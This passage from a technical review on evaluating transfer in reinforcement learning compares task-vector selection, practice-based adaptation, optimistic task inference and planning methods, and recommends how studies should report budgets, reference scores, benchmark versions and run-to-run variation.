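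Researchers disagree about how many features an agent needs. With HILP features in the medium AntMaze, the success rate using OLS fell from 74% with 50 dimensions to 9% with 500. Using BLS, it stayed between 80% and 88% at every size from 25 to 1,000. So some failures that seem to come from the features may instead come from how the agent chooses its task vector.

The adjustment took less than a second on OGBench and 1.4 seconds on HumEnv, using one graphics card, so there seems to be little practical reason to forbid it. The choice of λ is a greater concern, because sparse rewards need a small value and gradual ones need a large value. A tester should fix its value before seeing any scores on the new task.

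### Searching with and without practice

ZOL, which Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, searches for a better task vector by estimating how each candidate policy would score. It first compares how often the policy would visit a state with how common that state is in the data:

w(s) = share of the policy's visits / share of the data ≈ (1 − γ) × (average F at the start · B(s))

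It then averages w(s) × (r(s) − average reward) over the labelled data. A state that is rare in the data but common under the policy gets a large weight, so a rare high reward is less likely to be outweighed by the other rewards. ZOL follows the gradient of this estimate for 100 to 200 steps, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the original task vector.

Sikchi and colleagues let the agent practise instead. Both of their methods start from the usual task vector and leave the pretrained policy network unchanged:

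- *ReLA* trains a small extra network to estimate the value that the agent's predicted reward leaves out. It then adjusts the task vector to increase the corrected value.
- *LoLA* tries several nearby task vectors from the same state, runs each for a fixed number of steps and moves towards the ones that earned more. This requires the ability to restart from states visited earlier, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

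In only 20 episodes, LoLA improved returns by about 10% on standard control tasks and 40% on HumEnv. ReLA sometimes got worse before it improved, and it ran at about 14 steps per second, compared with 2,200 for LoLA. Fine-tuning the whole policy network was much less reliable. On HumEnv, it destroyed the agent's skill within a few steps, and the agent did not recover quickly.

These gains are good evidence that the agents already had better policies than the ones they chose. In a separate experiment, Sikchi and colleagues searched for task vectors using either the true reward or the agent's approximation of it. Using the true reward consistently led to better policies, so the approximation was part of the original problem.

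Later comparisons are less favourable to practice. All scores in the table's FB column use the agent's usual task vector. The first two rows come from Asadulaev and colleagues, and the third comes from Tu and colleagues.

| Test | Practice for ReLA and LoLA | FB | ReLA | LoLA | ZOL | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL, average return | 300 episodes | 592.5 | 585.8 | 616.9 | 627.2 | – |
| OGBench, eight datasets | 300 episodes | 45% | 39% | 42% | 47% | – |
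| OGBench, nine datasets | 20 episodes | 40.8% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 44.8% |

Practice with LoLA helped on ExORL, where most rewards change gradually as the agent improves. It made little difference on OGBench, probably because a reward given only at the goal gives no guidance when every trial run fails. Averaged over all five kinds of features, LoLA scored 27.7% and ReLA 20.8% after 20 episodes of practice, both below the 28.7% that OLS scored with no practice.

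Tuning may account for a good deal of ZOL's advantage in the table, where it scores 627.2. Asadulaev and colleagues chose its settings separately for each ExORL task. When they tried 72 combinations of settings on the same 16 tasks, the averages for individual settings all fell between 593 and 597, barely above FB's 592.5. Choosing settings by their scores on the new task is also a form of feedback, even though ZOL itself never acts in the environment.

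### Learning the reward by acting

Bagot and colleagues treat the choice of policy as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one found so far. Here the machines are the stored policies. Trying an unfamiliar policy may reveal where the rewards are, but it may earn less in the meantime than using a familiar one.

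OpTI-BFM, which Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) presented in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, works on the same principle. At each step, it does the following:

1. It fits a task vector to the rewards seen so far and works out which other vectors are still plausible.
2. It scores candidate policies by

predicted features · estimated task vector + β × uncertainty about the reward for those features

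3. It takes one action from the policy with the highest score, observes the reward and updates its estimate.

If the agent in the corridor walks right and finds nothing, it becomes less uncertain about the right end and more likely to try the left. An agent could also learn this plan through meta-reinforcement learning, but OpTI-BFM needs no training on earlier exploration problems.

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM with FB on 12 tasks for the walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched an agent whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled states. LoLA was slower when it had to start from an uninformed task vector and could not restart from chosen states. The agent with 50,000 labelled states used least squares, so matching that agent does not mean that OpTI-BFM found the best policy available.

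In theory, the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the length of the task vector, so running four times as many episodes halves the limit on the average loss per episode. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward that the features can express. It covers only the version that changes its task vector between episodes, not the one that changes it at every step, which learned faster in the experiments.

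OpTI-BFM can follow a reward that keeps changing if it gives old observations less weight. In one test, the walker's target speed gradually rose or fell during a single episode of 30,000 steps. The agent struggled when it weighted all observations equally, much as DreamerV2 did when old records filled its replay buffer. But when it reduced the weight of old observations too quickly, it stayed too uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour.

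Bagot and colleagues provide more limited evidence. On a 9 × 9 grid with noisy rewards, their agent needed about 100 to 150 observations to find the best policy, although labelling every cell once would have taken only 81. It also explored only the differences that its features could represent. When the features recorded which region the agent was in, it had no reason to visit the far corners.

### Planning towards a new goal

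A planner can build a new sequence of actions instead of choosing a stored policy. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. Its method, PLDM, learns to turn an image into a list of numbers and to predict how an action will change that list. Given a goal image, it searches for actions whose predicted results come close to the goal's list, takes the first action and plans again.

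One study compared PLDM with four goal-conditioned methods and HILP, using 23 datasets from simple navigation environments. In one environment, the agent had to move between two rooms connected by a door. The table gives success rates, in per cent, with good data and with data where no path passed through the door.

| Method | Good data | No paths through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
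| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM had the lowest score when the data were good. When the data included no paths through the door, it beat all the goal-conditioned methods but came far behind HILP. Its advantage was clearest with only a few thousand transitions, when it still succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method.

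Sobal and colleagues also changed the kind of task. Agents trained for the two-room environment had to avoid a pursuer, without further training. The researchers reversed PLDM's objective, so that it searched for actions leading away from the pursuer's position, and reversed the direction in which HILP tried to move. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned methods could not be tested this way because they accept only a state to reach. The comparison left out FB, which can represent a state to avoid, so it does not show that planning is better than zero-shot methods in general.

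The main drawback is the time planning takes. Evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating the methods without a planner. This matters more than the one-second delay for BLS because PLDM has to plan again at every step. A slow planner may work for choosing a delivery route but be too slow to keep a robot upright.

### Which budgets to report

The methods above spend quite different resources, so their scores mean little without a record of what each agent received and did.

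| Method | Information about the new goal | Practice | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Labelled states | None | One regression |
| BLS | Labelled states | None | 500 gradient steps, about a second |
| ZOL | Labelled states | None | 100 to 200 gradient steps |
| LoLA and ReLA | Labelled states, then rewards while acting | 20 to 300 episodes | Repeated updates during practice |
| OpTI-BFM | Rewards while acting | About 5 episodes | Up to 128 candidate policies compared at each step |
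| PLDM | A goal state | None | A new search at each step |

A fair test should therefore report:

- how many rewards or labelled states the agent received, and who or what supplied them
- how many steps it took in the environment, and whether it could restart from any state
- how long it computed before its first action and for each later action, and on what hardware
- which parts of the agent changed after it received the goal
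- how many settings the researchers tried, and whether they used scores on the target task to choose among them

A test should also score the agent at several budgets, for example before any practice and then after five and 20 episodes. The score before practice would satisfy those who want a strict test, and the later ones would show how much a little experience helps. The budgets should not be combined into a single total, because the effort they require varies too much. A simulator can label 50,000 states with almost no effort, but a person making one judgement a second would need nearly 14 hours. The same person would need about 83 minutes to supply the 5,000 rewards that OpTI-BFM used.

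## Disagreement over which comparisons show that transfer happened

Two researchers can agree on how much practice and computation to allow an agent and still disagree about whether its score shows transfer, because they may compare the score with different things. Common choices are a random policy, a new agent with equal practice, a policy that ignores the goal, and an agent trained on the same data to serve as an upper reference point.

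### One result and four reference scores

Suppose a robot arm has learned to slide a block to the centre of a table. A tester picks ten new target positions and lets the arm practise briefly on each. Seven are so close to the centre that a block left at the centre still counts as a success, and the other three are near the edges. The table of success rates uses invented numbers.

| Policy | Seven near targets | Three far targets | All ten |
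|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New agent, equal practice | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Always slides to the centre | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Pretrained agent | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| Top-line | 100% | 80% | 94% |

The pretrained agent scores 76%, compared with 30% for the new agent and 70% for a policy that ignores the goal. That policy scores so high because most of the new goals resemble the old one, so the pretrained agent's lead over the new agent is weak evidence of transfer. On the three far targets, the pretrained agent does worse than the new agent, which is negative transfer.

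A random policy shows how well an agent could do by luck, but beating it is only weak evidence of transfer. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games to seek events they could not predict, without any game reward. Two versions of these agents collected more game reward than a random agent, one in 70% of the games and the other in 75%.

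Comparing the trained agent with a new agent that gets equal practice on the changed goal shows whether the earlier training helped, although the answer can depend on the learning-curve measure. The comparison loses most of its value in a zero-shot test, because neither agent practices on the changed goal and the new agent is therefore an untrained network.

Comparing the agent with a goal-blind policy shows whether the agent responds to the goal. This check matters for Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 because their designers deliberately chose training tasks similar in structure to the test tasks, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. A tester can also give a trained agent the wrong goal description. If the agent still achieves the right goal just as often, it is probably not using the description.

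A top-line shows how much better an agent could have done with the same data. The arm reaches 76/94, or 81%, of its top-line, but the goal-blind policy reaches 74%. A more informative scale starts at the goal-blind score:

(76 − 70) / (94 − 70) = 25%

The top-line also needs a fair amount of training. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on 27 memory games for 100 million steps in total, or about 3.7 million per game. Their reference agents trained for 15 million steps on a single game. Because the multi-game agent first had to work out which game it was playing, they gave it one unscored attempt before the comparison.

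Whether the arm's result counts as transfer therefore depends on the claim being tested. The comparison with the new agent shows that earlier training was useful for this set of targets, but the comparison with the goal-blind policy shows that the agent can barely follow a new goal.

### Fine-tuning or meta-reinforcement learning?

A comparison can also mislead by leaving out a simple rival. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, argued that studies of meta-reinforcement learning should include one: train a single policy on many tasks at once, then fine-tune it on the new task. They tested this on three benchmarks:

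- In CoinRun, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones.
- In RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, agents trained on ten tasks and then tried an eleventh, with up to two demonstrations.
- In Atari, agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others.

Mandi and colleagues found that fine-tuning did as well as or better than the meta-learning methods RL², PEARL and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML). RL² did not improve on new CoinRun levels. In RLBench, PEARL started out performing as well as the other pretrained agents but did not improve, so they credit its score to pretraining rather than adaptation. In Atari, agents trained from scratch were competitive with all the pretrained ones, so fine-tuning's good result there is not evidence of transfer, although it is evidence against meta-learning.

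The tests suited fine-tuning in some ways. They gave agents two million steps of practice, which is a lot for methods designed to adapt within a few episodes. An agent could also recognise each task from a single image, so it had little reason to learn to infer a hidden goal. Mandi and colleagues suspect that this is why PEARL failed. They accept that earlier studies found meta-reinforcement learning effective on variations of one task, such as running forwards or backwards. Their own results are therefore weaker evidence about cases where the scene looks the same and only the reward changes.

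*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) reports a later test on three simulated bodies, in which agents had between 1 and 50 examples to imitate. Multi-task pretraining again beat meta-learning, although both used the same type of data. But the agents were copying behaviour, so they did not have to find a goal through reward.

Grigsby and colleagues suggest that meta-learning agents struggle with many tasks partly because the tasks with the largest returns dominate training. They changed the training objectives so that the size of the returns mattered less. On familiar tasks, the 45 training families of ML45, this more than doubled the success rate originally reported for RL² after the same 100 million steps. To check for adaptation, they compared first and second attempts in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions,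 and found that the first attempt helped on only a few tasks.

Neither approach has proved clearly better when goals change. A direct test would keep the scene the same, hide the new reward from both kinds of agent, and score them both after a few episodes and after long practice.

### Two versions of Meta-World's rewards

Even the right comparison can mislead if the scores come from different versions of a benchmark. Meta-World's developers replaced its original reward functions, and many papers did not state which version they had used. In the task of picking up and placing an object, the original reward rose to about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one rises to 10. Papers reported success rates as percentages under both versions, so the scores looked comparable.

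McLean and colleagues reran several methods with both sets of rewards. The table shows success rates on ten tasks, all of which the agents had trained on. The first column comes from the 2024 paper in which Hendawy and colleagues introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | Rerun, original rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
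| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The published comparison put MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization, but it used MOORE's score on the new rewards and Soft Modularization's score on the original ones. When both methods used the same rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead on the new version and ten points ahead on the original. The change in rewards does not explain every discrepancy between scores. PaCo's own paper reported 71.6%, which is close to the rerun on the new rewards but well below the 85.4% in the later paper.

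The change also affected tests on new tasks. RL² did much worse with the original rewards, probably because it receives the reward as an input and the large numbers made training difficult. MAML's results hardly differed. The low scores for RL² in the first Meta-World paper may therefore be partly due to the scale of the rewards.

In 2021, *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* had already attributed the gap between its baseline scores and the published ones to the rewritten rewards. McLean and colleagues now offer both versions in one package and urge researchers to name the version they use and rerun the baselines instead of copying old scores. Naming the version is still not enough to make results comparable if researchers change what the agent sees, for example by revealing goal coordinates that the official protocol hides.

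### Information that leaks into a test

An agent that is supposed to have no information about the target reward may also get some, for example from the signal that an episode has ended. In the Atari game Breakout, players who survive longer usually score more, and Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get a high score if its only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from their reward-free training. Their agents still tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

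In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) measured how much the signal can help. They compared their own method, VISR, which trained for 250 million steps without rewards and then 100,000 steps with them, with an agent that never saw a game reward and learned only to stay alive. The results below cover 57 games, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a person scores 100.

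| Agent | Mean | Median | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only to stay alive | 41.19 | 0.29 | 8 |
| VISR, before seeing rewards | 49.66 | 3.77 | 7 |
| VISR, after 100,000 steps with rewards | 109.16 | 8.99 | 12 |

Before it saw any rewards, VISR reached human level in fewer games than the agent that only tried to survive. A good score in some games is therefore weak evidence that reward-free training taught an agent anything beyond survival. The survival agent's median score of 0.29 shows that survival helped little in a typical game. Survival cannot explain a good score when every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, as in ExORL's walker and cheetah tasks.

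Information also leaks when researchers use scores on the target task to choose an agent's settings. If they try 20 equally good settings, and chance varies the measured scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score will be about 9 points too high on average. This bias may explain much of ZOL's advantage on ExORL. Researchers can avoid it by tuning on one set of rewards and testing on another.

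Reporting an agent's best score during training has a similar effect. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that this was partly why CURL, an Atari method, had seemed better than an older method called DER. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

### Seeds, intervals and averages

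A *random seed* is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. The same agent trained with different seeds can get very different scores, yet many papers report only three to ten runs.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five Atari methods 100 times each and repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score over 26 games varied so much between groups that a reliable comparison would need about 50 to 100 runs. They also re-examined published results on a set of robot-control tasks and found that most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat.

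Few researchers can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a *confidence interval*, a range of plausible values for the true average. To calculate one, they redraw runs at random within each task, recompute the overall score and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This procedure keeps the list of tasks fixed, so a narrow interval on a benchmark with five goals means the average for those five is estimated precisely, but it doesn't indicate how well agents would do on a sixth.

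They also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme results than the mean, and more precise than the median when there are few runs. But it can hide failure. Suppose two agents each attempt eight goals:

| Agent | Scores on the eight goals | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
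| A | 0, 0, 80, 80, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 62.5 | 80 |
| B | 62.5 on every goal | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Agent A fails completely on two goals, and the interquartile mean discards its scores on both. The ordinary mean also hides the failure, as DCRL's average did in the large HumanoidMaze. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. The plot would show that a quarter of A's scores are 0, but a reader would still need a list of scores by goal to see which goals A failed.

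An agent can also fail in some runs and succeed in others on the same goal. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. A confidence interval would not show this, because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of runs grows. The standard deviation can also hide such failures. If 30 runs score 0 and 70 score 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 193 to 927. That range excludes every failed run and includes scores that no run reached. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which in this example is 0 to 800.

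### Can benchmark scores rank methods?

In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper on a reinforcement-learning algorithm implicitly makes a claim about generalization. Readers care about Atari scores mainly as evidence that an improvement will carry over to their own problem, which the paper usually does not specify. The field has many benchmarks but no agreed way to turn their results into a ranking of methods. Vinitsky considers this a more important problem than weak statistics, and better statistics would not solve it.

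Vinitsky thinks this is why researchers still use variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old. They trust it because it has worked on games, robots and language models, while a table of benchmark scores gives them little reason to try something newer. FB lost first place when other researchers compared it with different methods and used different settings, and results like this make such tables hard to trust.

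Vinitsky's remedy is to test methods on a very large number of benchmarks and adopt changes that improve on the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. Vinitsky also raises the obvious objection that this would take a lot of computation. Even 50 seeds can be too few for a statistically significant result, a point Vinitsky takes from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023). Faster simulators would help, but they favour methods that need a lot of experience over those that need a lot of computation for each step. They would do little for agents that learn from fixed datasets, as most zero-shot methods do.

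A single ranking may be the wrong aim. In OGBench, the best method depended on the kind of task, so an overall winner would be a poor choice for many users. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the ranking of Atari methods changed with how the scores were combined. Some useful findings don't require a ranking, such as the LoCA result that outdated records in a replay buffer can stop an agent from adapting.

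This reply is persuasive for transfer, where the user often knows the environment and roughly what the new goals will be. But it does not justify the lack of agreed procedures, because a user who needs a method for stitching still has to know which published scores to believe. Separate rankings for each kind of goal change, with fixed budgets and reference scores, would be more useful than a single list and take less work to produce.

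### What a report of transfer should contain

A study should report how much practice and computation it allowed, how it chose its settings, and any other details readers need to check what its score means. For the robot arm, such a report could look as follows.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Only the target position, with seven of ten targets close enough for the old behaviour to succeed |
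| Reference scores | Random 5%, new agent 30%, goal-blind 70%, top-line 94% |
| Score for each goal | All ten listed separately, before and after practice |
| Variation between runs | Number of runs, a confidence interval for the average, and the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Other information received | Whether episodes ended early and what the agent could learn from that |
| Version | The simulator, reward function and rule for success, and which baselines the researchers reran |

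*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows part of this practice by giving a separate fine-tuning curve for each new environment. Some of the other items take almost no extra work, so even a study limited to a few runs can include them. A random policy needs no training, and the source policy with its old goal can usually serve as the goal-blind reference.
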